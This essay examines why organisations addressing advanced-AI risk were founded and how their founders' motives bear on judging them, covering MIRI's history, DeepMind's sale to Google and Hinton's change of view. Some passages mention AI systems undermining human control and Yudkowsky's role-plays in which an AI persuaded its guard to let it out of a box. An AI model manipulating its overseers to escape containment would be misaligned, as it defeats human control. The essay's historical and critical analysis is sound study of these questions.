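# Why organisations were founded to address the risks of advanced AI, and how their motives bear on judging them

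## What a motive is and how it can be known

Advanced AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than present systems will do very great harm, because people misuse it or because nobody can control it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The gravest danger is existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define loss of control as when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes under loss of control both people passively giving up control and AI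 systems actively undermining it. Experts disagree widely about how likely these outcomes are. Some consider extinction plausible, as Bengio and colleagues report, while others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October of that year, rates loss of control as only weakly plausible but supports continued monitoring.

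People worried about advanced AI before they founded organisations to address its risks. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each could build a cleverer successor. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to show people how to control it. Anyone who accepts this argument has a reason to start work on control early, because that work has to be finished before the machine is. But *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, and people who wanted to work on it had almost nowhere to go. So people founded institutes to study the danger, and later campaign groups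 to press for caution. They also founded companies to build AGI themselves, reasoning that somebody would build it anyway and that it had better be somebody careful. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies whose stated goal is to build it. The early money came from a small group of private donors, according to *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff). In the 2010s the field grew close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing most good per dollar or hour.

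Founders have mostly given fear, curiosity or public benefit as their reasons, while critics have suspected rivalry, money, status and a wish for control. These suspicions matter more than usual here because the central warning is about events that have not happened, and people who cannot check a warning against events tend to look at who is giving it. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the field's concerns may be confirmed only in the future, so its members get little useful feedback on whether their strategies work.

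### Motive, reason, mission and incentive

Suppose a government taxes sugary drinks. Ministers announce that the tax will reduce child obesity, and some of them also own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. This example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action*. With a few additions, it will show the differences between four things that people often confuse when arguing about AI organisations.

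The ministers' stated reason is obesity. A motive is what actually moves a person to act, and theirs may be the children's health, the shares, or both. A mission is the purpose an organisation states for itself, often in a legal document. If parliament set up the health ministry by a statute "to protect public health", that is the ministry's mission, whoever the minister is. An incentive is a reward or penalty that an organisation's situation attaches to an action, whatever its members want. If the treasury keeps the revenue, every finance minister has an incentive to keep the tax, even one who disagrees with it.

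The shares are also an incentive for the ministers who hold them, but they may not be a motive. A minister might own shares and never think about them, so an outsider who finds them in a public register doesn't yet know whether they influenced anything the minister did. Critics of AI companies often show that a founder stood to gain and conclude that he acted for that reason. They may be right, but the prospect of gain is not enough evidence by itself.

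The reason a person gives for an act can differ from their motive without the person lying. Philosophers distinguish the consideration that a person takes to favour an act from whatever else explains it. Othello kills Desdemona because, as he sees it, she has been unfaithful. Jealousy also explains the killing, but it is not a premise in his reasoning, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not count it as part of his "motivating reason". The everyday word "motive" covers both, and this broad sense is the useful one for judging founders. A man who starts an AI laboratory partly out of rivalry may think only of the danger when he considers why he did it, and may sincerely give that as his reason.

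A person can also act from more than one motive. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, someone hoovers the house early in the morning because there will be no time later and because the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. The question of which was her real reason may have no answer. She may also have weighed the fact that the noise would disturb a second, considerate neighbour and hoovered anyway, so her hoovering does not prove that she did not care about him.

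An organisation's motive is harder to know than a person's. Its founders may disagree about why they are founding it. Researchers may join for the problem, the salary or the colleagues, and a funder may want something else. Ten years later, managers who were not there at the start may be running it under the same written mission. "The organisation's motive" is at best shorthand for the motives of the people who made a particular decision at a particular time.

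Even a researcher who only wants to record stated goals has to decide whose statements count. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted statements by a project and its team members, gave most weight to those of its leaders, and left out those of parent companies. The 2017 edition had a looser rule about related organisations, so a project's recorded goal could in principle differ between the editions even if nobody's aims had changed.

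### The motives that recur

A handful of motives turn up repeatedly in what founders and their critics have written:

- Fear of catastrophe: the person thinks that advanced AI could kill or disempower everyone and wants to prevent it.
- Fear of a rival getting there first: the person expects somebody to build AGI and dreads its being a particular company, country or individual.
- Curiosity: the person wants to know how intelligence works, or whether a machine can have it.
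- Public benefit: the person expects AI to bring cures, knowledge or wealth and wants people in general to have them.
- Money: the person wants the salary, the shares or the profits.
- Status: the person wants the regard of colleagues, investors or posterity.
- Control: the person wants a say, perhaps the final say, over a technology that could decide who holds power.

Most important decisions fit several motives. Someone might found a company to build AGI ahead of a careless competitor because they feared catastrophe, disliked the competitor, wanted to be rich, or trusted nobody else with the result. An observer can't identify the motive from the act alone, and so turns to the records that people leave behind.

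### The kinds of record, from weakest to strongest

The ranking below is based roughly on how much someone would have to give up to produce each record without having the motive, not on how much the record reveals about a person's thinking. A diary would rank above a budget on the second measure.

Public statements are the easiest evidence of motive to produce. Founders make them to donors, recruits, customers and regulators, all of whom prefer some motives to others. A survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active AGI projects in 2020, about half of them in private corporations. More than half of the projects stated humanitarian goals, and intellectual goals were the next most common. Many were trying to turn AGI into a product, yet few stated profit as a goal. None stated military advantage or personal benefit to the builders as a goal, though earlier writers on AGI had discussed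 both. The researchers coded only explicit statements and ignored context, so a company counted as seeking profit only if it or its team said so. They warn that profit may well be a goal of companies that never mention it. The figures are six years old and are a poor guide to the present industry, but there is no obvious reason why companies should have become more open about money since. The survey does not show that the humanitarian statements were false, but they are weak evidence of motive because sincere and insincere founders would publish much the same thing. In May 2023, for example, leaders of several AI companies joined hundreds of experts in a one-sentence call to treat extinction from AI as a global priority. Some newspapers took it as a warning, while others raised the possibility that it was public relations or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour.

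Interviews and memoirs give more detail but are subject to hindsight. Golden (1992), in *The Past Is the Past or Is It*, asked chief executives to report their firms' current strategies, then asked them two years later what those strategies had been. In 58 percent of cases the two accounts disagreed. The errors seemed systematic, and Golden suggested faulty memory or a wish to put past behaviour in a good light. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997), in *Retrospective reports in organizational research*, re-examined the study and thought the situation "not so dire", because retrospective reports are usable if the measure that produces them is reliable enough. In his reply, *Further remarks on retrospective accounts in organizational and strategic management research* (1997), Golden complained that they had not fully represented his work, and noted that researchers had gone on using such reports,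 perhaps with more precautions.

The more pessimistic reading seems safer for founders' motives. The executives were recalling a strategy over two years, whereas a founder in a magazine interview is often recalling a state of mind from ten years back, after the venture has become famous and controversial. An interviewer who asks "why did you start it?" also lacks the kind of tested measure that the critics' defence requires. And people tend to remember the past as tidier than it was, with good decisions following from good analyses.

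Private letters and diaries avoid hindsight, because the writers did not yet know how things would turn out. Rowlinson and his co-authors, writing about how to research the past of organisations, treat work from archives and work from retrospective accounts as different modes of enquiry. But private papers can still mislead. Letter writers have a reader in mind, and an email asking a rich man for money will dwell on what he fears. A diarist may be trying out a thought that he drops the next morning. When private papers become public through a lawsuit, the lawyers on each side have picked the passages that help their client, and a single damaging line can come to represent years of correspondence.

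Motives are harder to fake in a legal charter, since founders who sign one give up some freedom. A nonprofit is an organisation that may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. A founder who chooses that form gives up one route to wealth, though he can still draw a salary and gain considerable status and control. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. This duty leaves directors wide discretion, and a purpose such as "benefiting humanity" is broad enough to cover almost any decision. Founders may also choose a legal form for its tax treatment or its appeal to recruits. They can sometimes amend the charter later, and its force depends on whether anyone has the legal standing and the will to enforce it.

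Spending shows how people used resources that they could have used otherwise. An institute that describes itself as devoted to safety but spends nearly everything on something else gives outsiders reason to doubt the description. However, someone chose the categories in the accounts, and most spending serves more than one purpose. The same computers can be used to study dangerous behaviour and to run a commercial product. High salaries might reflect greed, or the going rate for people whom a richer company is trying to hire away. Budgets also reflect the wishes of funders, which may differ from the staff's.

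The best evidence of a motive is what decision-makers do when the organisation's stated purpose conflicts with their own interests. When being careful is also good business, careful behaviour fits both commitment to the mission and self-interest. An observer learns more when a company delays a product that would have made money, or when a founder gives up voting control that he could have kept. This evidence can still mislead. Outsiders seldom know how much was given up, and a delay "for safety" may suit a company whose product was not ready. People can also give up money to gain status. Conversely, a founder who gives way under pressure may have been sincere but outvoted. Conduct ten years after the founding is evidence about the people in charge at that time, who may not be the ones who wrote the mission.

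### The four judgements

An observer who is fairly confident about a motive must still work out what it is supposed to change. Critics and defenders of AI organisations often shift between four different answers.

One question is whether a claim is true. In the case of the tax, the claim is that taxing sugary drinks reduces child obesity; in the case of AI, it may be that a superintelligence could escape human control. Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim only because of where it came from. Another question is whether research is sound, which depends on whether the ministry's obesity study, or a laboratory's test of its own model, used a good method and reported everything it found. A study's soundness doesn't settle whether the claim it supports is true, since a bad study may support a true claim and a good one may, by bad luck, support a false one.

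Judging whether an organisation can be relied on means predicting what its people will do, such as whether the ministers will keep the tax after they have sold their shares, or whether a company will hold back a dangerous model when a competitor has just released one. An organisation might publish excellent research and still break a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

The last is whether the founders deserve praise or blame, which is easily confused with a judgement of what they did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a host who serves his guests a cake without knowing that it is poisoned. Some philosophers hold that serving it was wrong because the cake was in fact poisoned, but that the host has an excuse if his ignorance was not his own fault. Others hold that he was justified, given what he knew. On either view he may well escape blame, even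 though his guests have eaten poison. A founder who set up a company in good faith and thereby hastened the race he feared would be in much the same position.

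## The Singularity Institute: founded to hasten superintelligence, then devoted to preventing disaster

In July 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a twenty-year-old American who wrote about AI on internet mailing lists, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, his co-founders were Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, and Sabine Stoeckel, later Sabine Atkins. Yudkowsky used "Singularity" to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human's, and the founders wanted to bring it about soon. The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and its leaders now want governments to stop anyone from building such an intelligence.

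### The plan of 2000

In April 1999, before the Singularity Institute existed, Yudkowsky announced a mailing list for people who wanted to reach the Singularity "as fast as possible". Its charter, which he posted as *LIST: Singularitarians* (Yudkowsky, 1999), ruled out nearly all discussion of ethics and any debate about whether a future was desirable in principle. He vetted applicants for intelligence and dedication, but expected to require less dedication from "any random millionaire" who showed an interest.

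Yudkowsky (1999) proposed an institute in *The Plan to Singularity*, which he released in full on 1 January 2000. A nonprofit would fund a "seed AI", a program that starts out less intelligent than a person but repeatedly redesigns itself, using its improved abilities each time, until it surpasses everyone. He set 2010 as the target date and thought 2005 would be better. Volunteers around the world would write the core software in the open. He expected much of the public to dislike the idea, so he advised supporters to fight attempts to regulate AI and to evade any regulations that passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or China.

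He was in a hurry because he expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, to make possible a war that could wipe out humanity, and he thought a superhuman AI was the best hope of preventing it. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology," he wrote. The institute was therefore founded partly out of fear of human extinction.

By the time the institute existed, he had dropped the open-source scheme in favour of a small private team. When the institute gained tax-exempt status in 2001, he sent a notice to the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, which published it as *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. He wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by building the first superhuman AI. He also mentioned work on "Friendly AI", AI whose goals make it benevolent towards people. On its tax forms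 for 2000 to 2006, the institute described its mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So the founders cared about safety early on, as a feature of the AI they intended to build.

### The argument that failed

Yudkowsky described his change of mind in a series of blog posts in 2008, which are now on LessWrong, a discussion site he founded. He came across the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1996 and, as he recalls in *My Childhood Death Spiral* (Yudkowsky, 2008), knew at once that he would spend his life creating one. When somebody asked him how he knew that a superintelligence would be moral, he took the question as the usual refusal to admit how much intelligence matters. He reasoned that he had worked out his own ethics using his intelligence, so a greater intelligence would surely work out better ones.

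By 1997 Yudkowsky thought he had proved that building a superintelligence was right, and he reconstructs the argument in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (Yudkowsky, 2008). He reasoned that life either has meaning or has none. If it has none, all outcomes are worth the same, so this possibility can be ignored when deciding what to do. If it does have meaning, people should build a mind clever enough to find out what that meaning is, since they have never managed to agree on it themselves. If anyone objected that such a mind might kill everybody, his answer was that either doing so would be right or nothing was right, in which case the objector had no grounds for complaint.

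The cancelling step is valid, because a possibility in which every act is equally good can't favour one act over another. The proof fails later because it relies on two assumptions that Yudkowsky says he never examined: that any mind which worked out what it "should" do would feel bound to do it, and that whatever could bind every possible mind is what people mean by "right". Without them, a machine could understand human morality perfectly and have no reason to act on it.

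Yudkowsky came to see this gradually. In 2001, by his account in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he regarded Friendly AI as a precaution, to be built in "just to be sure". The next year he published a draft chapter on human intelligence, and when a reader asked whether he was modelling AI too closely on people, he dismissed the question. He says, with some embarrassment, that he changed his mind because of a science-fiction story he was trying to write about a physical device that forced certain outcomes to happen. Human intelligence and natural selection also push events towards a narrow range of outcomes, and natural selection does it without a mind. He began to think of an AI as another "optimization process", which would steer the world towards whatever goal its makers had given it, however pointless. He then looked again at his 1997 design and concluded that it would have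 wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within reach into all-purpose tools such as "computers without programs to run".

*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008) places the decisive moment in late 2002, when Yudkowsky accepted that he wasn't ready to build anything and had to stop. He had first noticed the problem in 2001. As reasons for not stopping then, he mentions loss of status and reluctance to slow down on the way to a Singularity that seemed "so right and so necessary", but he thinks the main reason was that he could not bear to give up saying he was ready to start coding.

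The institute now planned to solve the theory of Friendly AI before building the machine. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who would soon co-found the AI company DeepMind, objected in the comments that a small group attempting a harder version of the problem was unlikely to finish first, and so unlikely to affect the future at all. Yudkowsky replied that he had watched other researchers ignore basic dangers because someone else might "take the prize". He thought that anyone who wanted to see the problem clearly had to be able to forget about rivals and time pressure. Eight years earlier, he had drawn up a plan in which time pressure determined nearly everything.

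### How far to trust the memoir

Yudkowsky was writing six to twelve years after the events. The chief executives in Golden's study, described earlier, often misreported their firms' strategies after two years. Yudkowsky admits that people who were there had already corrected him once, that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the year, and that he finds his old writing too painful to reread. The index to the series, *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (Yudkowsky and Ruby), puts the final change in 2003, not 2002. One reader who had followed him at the time thought that most of the change had happened a year earlier than he said, and remembered intense relief when his long paper on Friendly AI came out in "late 2000 or early 2001". That date was also slightly wrong, because the first draft appeared in April 2001.

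The memoir is more believable because few people would invent a past in which they nearly designed something that would end the world. But Yudkowsky was writing for readers who admired people for admitting mistakes, and one of them welcomed the "how stupid I have been" posts as a change from the "how smart I am" ones. The story also helped his case in 2008, because it suggested that the researchers he was trying to persuade might be overlooking the danger, as he said he had for six years.

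Documents from the time confirm the beginning of the story. The 1999 charter and the 2000 plan show as much impatience as he remembers feeling. *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a mailing-list post from September 1998, draws the same division between a meaningful and a meaningless life, and its writer is willing to accept "a painful death" for the entire human race.

The break in 2002 looks less sudden in the documents than in Yudkowsky's memoir. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already discussed whether a superhuman mind would be helpful or hostile. In March and July 2002 he played an AI locked in a box in two role-plays, and both times persuaded the person guarding it to let him out. The role-plays show that he was already worried about controlling AI. He may have remembered a change that took two years or more as a single awakening.

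The institute changed even more slowly. On 1 October 2002, *Major site upgrade at singinst.org* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced new web pages, including one called "Why Work Toward the Singularity". The mission on the tax forms stayed the same for another four years. Burden et al. say it is unclear exactly when the institute stopped trying to speed up advanced AI and turned to making it safe. The founder's aims changed well before the organisation's official purpose did, so a critic who relied on the tax forms would have misjudged him for years.

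### Karnofsky's assessment

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. In May 2012 he posted "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute" on LessWrong, where the institute's supporters would read it. He did not recommend the institute, and he thought withholding money from it would probably do more for its mission than donating.

He had three main objections to the institute's arguments. First, he thought an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" goal would be extremely dangerous even if the best experts had designed it, because they might have made a mistake and the machine would act on it with enormous power. He also thought the institute had neglected the difference between an agent and a tool. Google Maps works out a good route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to take it. A very capable AI might likewise propose plans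 and leave people to act on them, which would remove much of the danger. Finally, he thought the institute's picture of the future was unlikely because it depended on many separate things all turning out as the institute expected.

His objections to the organisation were blunter. He thought its arguments were weak, it had few impressive endorsements, and it avoided work that would have given it real-world feedback. Its staff seemed to him to believe, on thin evidence, that they were more rational than other people, and he saw little connection between much of what they did and their goal. He also rejected some supporters' argument that the stakes were so high that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation.

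Karnofsky did not accuse the institute of bad faith. He wrote that its staff and supporters would rather hear the whole truth than have him spare their feelings, and he called this high praise. The strength of his three objections to the institute's arguments doesn't depend on who ran it or why. Most of his other criticisms concern competence, and so bear on whether donors could rely on the institute to achieve what it promised. The mismatch he saw between its goals and activities comes closest to a point about motive, since how people spend their time is some evidence of what they want, but he used it as evidence that they were ineffective. His complaint about rationality is perhaps about vanity, which is compatible with sincerity.

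Yudkowsky replied by defending the arguments. He said that a route-finder is safe because its users know exactly what it is searching for. He argued that a machine searching for plans that affect the whole world would need some standard for ranking them, and that people could not check every consequence of a plan cleverer than any they could devise, so most of the original problem would remain. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, conceded much of the criticism of its past organisation and described what he was doing to improve it. He also accepted that the institute had not explained some of its answers clearly.

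The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had raised that last point in 2010, when he complained in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* that anyone who wanted a clear argument for the institute's central fear had to construct it for himself. Goertzel did so and found that the conclusion followed from the premises, but he rejected the premises. Karnofsky later changed his mind about several of these questions and, as a grantmaker, helped direct money to the institute.

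### From research to public warning

The institute took its present name soon afterwards. Yudkowsky has explained that "Singularity" had a narrow meaning in 2000 and has since picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". The staff gave up their annual conference and concentrated on mathematics, such as how an ideal reasoner should handle uncertainty about logic. The plan of 2000 had invited the whole world to help write the code, but in 2018 the staff decided to keep most new research private by default because they feared it might help people build dangerous systems.

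Then they largely lost hope that research would be finished in time. In 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect catastrophe. The next year he argued in *Time* magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, ranked the institute's priorities as policy, then communications, then research. MIRI set up a team to work on how governments could control AI development.

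In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a bestseller. They argue that if any company or country builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, it will kill everyone on Earth. In March 2026, Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* described him as best known for the book and his Harry Potter fan fiction.

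### Temperament, status and faith

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith traces Yudkowsky's outlook to a fundamental mistrust of Nature, which he calls "deep atheism". He recalls Yudkowsky's ridicule of biologists who hoped that predators would evolve to restrain their own breeding for the good of the group. Someone with that mistrust is unlikely to expect kindness from a new kind of mind. Carlsmith may well be right about the outlook, but it can hardly be a fixed trait that produced the warnings about AI, because at seventeen Yudkowsky trusted bare intelligence completely. By his own account, thinking about how evolution works helped change his mind, so the mistrust seems to be at least partly a result of his reasoning.

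Yudkowsky changed his mind two decades before his bestseller, when building AI earned credit among the people around him, and he gave fear of losing face as one reason he changed so late. The desire for status therefore seems unlikely to have caused the change. It is reasonable to suspect that it influences him now, because his reputation depends on his prediction and gives him an incentive to keep believing it. This may help explain why he has not changed his mind again.

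The comparison with religion is older than most of the organisations. Burden et al. note that the astronomer Martin Rees, in *Our Final Century*, likened belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect God to take the faithful up to heaven. Rees later co-founded a centre in Cambridge that studies existential risk, including the risk from AI. In August 2025 Cade Metz titled an article "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion". The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge had made a fuller version of the comparison in 2023, after the one-sentence statement on extinction. It argued that the most committed of the people who warn about AI believe what they say and aren't after money or favourable regulation, as cynics claim. In its view, they want to be hosts to a "silicon God" or, failing that, the prophets of a demon. It considered this worse than greed, because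 sincere conviction is harder to resist, but conceded that many of the signatories don't fit the description.

The comparison with religion has some basis. Yudkowsky intended to spend his life bringing a higher intelligence into the world, and his memoir includes a kind of litany about what "the apocalypse" does not owe anyone. But he rejects the label. When John Horgan asked him, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, whether he was religious in any way, he said no, and that humanity should admit religion was a mistake and leave it behind. In September 2000 he had told a mailing list that if his own "sacred words" proved wrong, "out I go with last week's dishwater". He did later give up the belief on which he had founded the institute, though he kept the institute and his central place in it.

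The religious explanation also fits opposite positions equally well. A need for a cosmic role would account for Yudkowsky's early plan to create a superintelligence by 2010 as well as his later view that nobody should create one. It may explain why he cares so much, but not why he changed sides. He did that because his 1997 argument failed, and whether the argument that replaced it is any better is a question about AI rather than his motives. A reader of The Algorithmic Bridge made a similar point in a comment, saying the motives weren't worth discussing because a dangerous AI was coming whatever they were.

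In July 2000 Yudkowsky wanted to create superintelligence, a wish that rested on a fear that humanity would destroy itself. Anyone who judged by the wish would have predicted an institute that raced to build AI and dodged regulators, and within a few years would have been wrong. The fear lasted, but it led him in the opposite direction once he changed his mind about what a superintelligence would do. His motives for founding the institute would have been a poor guide to its later work unless one also knew what he believed about AI and whether he was likely to go on believing it.

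## DeepMind, Safe Superintelligence and LawZero: scientists' curiosity and alarm

Shane Legg founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had retrained as a neuroscientist, and Mustafa Suleyman, who came from charity and policy work. They hoped to be the first to build advanced AI, although Legg had told Yudkowsky two years earlier that a small, cautious group was unlikely to get there first. DeepMind was an ordinary private company, and its early investors included Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who shared Legg's worries about advanced AI.

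Two other scientists later founded organisations out of similar worries. Ilya Sutskever set up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a for-profit company, in 2024, and Yoshua Bengio set up LawZero, a nonprofit, in 2025.

### What DeepMind's founders wanted

According to The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), Hassabis told an audience at the Royal Society in 2015 that DeepMind was an "Apollo Program" that would first solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. He spoke of artificial scientists that would work on disease, poverty and climate change. Framed this way, the work serves both curiosity and the public, so he never has to choose between them. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation published in the journal Daedalus, he said he had always been fascinated by what a computer can and can't model, and what the answer would tell us about reality.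 His career supports this claim, since he left the games industry to take a doctorate on memory and imagination, which was not an obvious route to money.

Hassabis also likes to win. *Book Review: The Infinity Machine*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about DeepMind, describes three sides of him, the gamer, the scientist and the visionary, and repeats the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that Hassabis was the most competitive person he had ever met. Mallaby talked to Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Those conversations give the book a lot of detail, but they also make Hassabis one of its main sources on his own motives.

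Legg's fear is better documented from the time. In a 2011 interview he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was within a year or so of human-level AI, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that nobody had a good estimate. He gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Such talk was unlikely to help his reputation. Legg told TIME that many people found it "completely bonkers", and that he used to bring it up to see how they would react.

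Legg had a safety reason for trying to build the technology he feared. He argued in the same interview that researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so purely abstract work on making one safe would be very shaky. Shortly before DeepMind began, he had sketched a parent organisation that would back several promising teams and work on general safety ideas in the background. Once a team made serious progress, everyone would concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

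The argument has some force, because it is hard to make something safe without knowing what it is. But people can study a design without building it, and Legg's plan left the hardest safety work until researchers would be most excited and their competitors most alarmed. He foresaw part of this difficulty, saying that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. His plan therefore needed a team that was ahead of everyone else and had the authority to slow down.

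### The sale to Google

In late 2013 DeepMind published results from a program that had learned to play seven Atari games with no instruction except to improve its score. Google bought the company weeks later, reportedly for half a billion dollars. The New Yorker reported that the sale had two unusual conditions: nobody could use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence, and an ethics board would oversee the research as it approached AGI.

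The conditions are good evidence that the founders' worries were sincere in 2014, because the founders used their bargaining power to get terms that earned them nothing and limited what the buyer could do with its purchase. The conditions were much less effective as safeguards.

DeepMind would not reveal who sat on the ethics board. The best-known meeting connected with it, held at Elon Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, helped to produce the competition Hassabis wanted to avoid. He had hoped to gather the best AI developers into one team, sometimes likened to the Manhattan Project, so that nobody would need to race. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, a LessWrong post that quotes Mallaby at length, DeepMind invited Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman in good faith. The two men listened to its plans and then backed OpenAI, whose founders feared what DeepMind might do. Mallaby writes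 that Hassabis felt they had used what they heard "to double-cross him".

The ban on military use may have restrained Google for some years, but outsiders have little way of checking. In July 2026 the commentary *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age* discussed the resignation of Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher. Turner had tried and failed to stop Google from letting the US Department of War use its models for "essentially whatever the government wants", in the commentary's words, including autonomous weapons. The commentary points out that Hassabis sold DeepMind on condition that something like this would not happen.

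The condition had an obvious weakness because it covered only DeepMind's work. That work was easy to identify in 2014, when a separate team in London was teaching software to play games. Once the same researchers were building Gemini, Google's main AI model, nobody could keep their work out of a military contract without excluding Gemini too. And after the sale, the people with most reason to enforce the condition against Google were its employees.

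### The bid for independence

DeepMind's managers spent years trying to regain some of the authority they had given up by selling the company to Google. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had asked for an independent legal structure for their most sensitive research, and that Google had ended the talks the month before (relayed in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*). The founders reportedly thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

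The founders' persistence suggests that they were serious about the conditions of 2014. It also fits a wish for control, because an independent DeepMind would have left Hassabis and his colleagues in charge of a technology that Google was paying for. Google had little reason to agree, and the founders had been in their strongest bargaining position before they sold.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made independence even less likely. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research teams*, reported that the aim was to "significantly accelerate" progress. Legg had wanted a team that could slow down when AGI came near, but DeepMind now belonged to a company trying to catch up.

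Hassabis gave up day-to-day control in August 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported that he would become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, while Koray Kavukcuoglu would run the unit and report to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. In memos to staff, Hassabis said that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to think about the big picture and influence what happened next, and Kavukcuoglu said that the mission had not changed and that they had to work with "absolute intention and velocity". The memos are consistent with Hassabis choosing the role that he thought gave him most influence, and also with Google wanting someone who would deliver products faster.

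By then he was also asking for a US government body to set standards for the most advanced AI companies, modelled on the regulator of American stockbrokers. He had already tried to restrain the technology through a contract and a corporate structure, but neither was strong enough to constrain Google.

### Hinton and the pull of discovery

Hinton also spoke at the Royal Society meeting in 2015. He had spent decades developing deep learning, the technique behind DeepMind's systems, and was working for Google. Afterwards he told Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had made many people worry about AI, that he did not expect AI to match humans before 2070 and that he thought political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why, then, he was doing the research. Hinton said he could give the usual arguments. "But the truth is that the prospect of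 discovery is too sweet," he added with an awkward smile.

The New Yorker's reporter was reminded of Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer said that when scientists see something "technically sweet", they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after they have succeeded.

Hinton may have been half joking, but his remark is unusually good evidence of motive because he made it to a critic, within earshot of a journalist, when he could have given more respectable reasons. He did not deny the danger. He might soon enjoy the discovery himself, while the harm would fall mostly on other people decades later. If he had stopped, others would probably have made the discovery anyway. Every researcher can reason like this, so a field can keep advancing even when many of its members are worried.

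Oppenheimer's order of events, with the argument about use coming after the technical work, causes a further problem. By the time that argument begins, the scientists have finished the part that only they could do, and other people can decide without them. Legg's plan had the same order, with the main safety effort coming after the breakthrough.

Hinton left Google in May 2023, saying that he wanted to speak freely about the risks. In an interview for The New Yorker's *Geoffrey Hinton: It's Far Too Late to Stop Artificial Intelligence*, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks", though he had already told the magazine in 2015 that less intelligent things did not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. His timeline had changed most. He had thought that AI more intelligent than people was thirty to fifty years away or more, but by 2023 he no longer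 thought so. Stopping was also easier for him than it would have been earlier, since he was 75 and had already made his great discoveries.

He had no remedy to offer at first. In 2023, MIT Sloan quoted him as wishing for a "nice, simple solution". *Are We Doomed?* (Galchen, 2024) recounts that the next January he cheerfully told a class at the University of Chicago that he had timed his life perfectly, because he would die "before the end". He has since become more definite about what governments should do. In autumn 2026, he and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in asking for an international body to oversee how developers contain AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks. The News' *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight body* notes that Yann LeCun, the third researcher often called a godfather of AI, did not sign. LeCun blames the recent incidents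 on poor engineering and sees no existential risk in them.

### Safe Superintelligence and the single product

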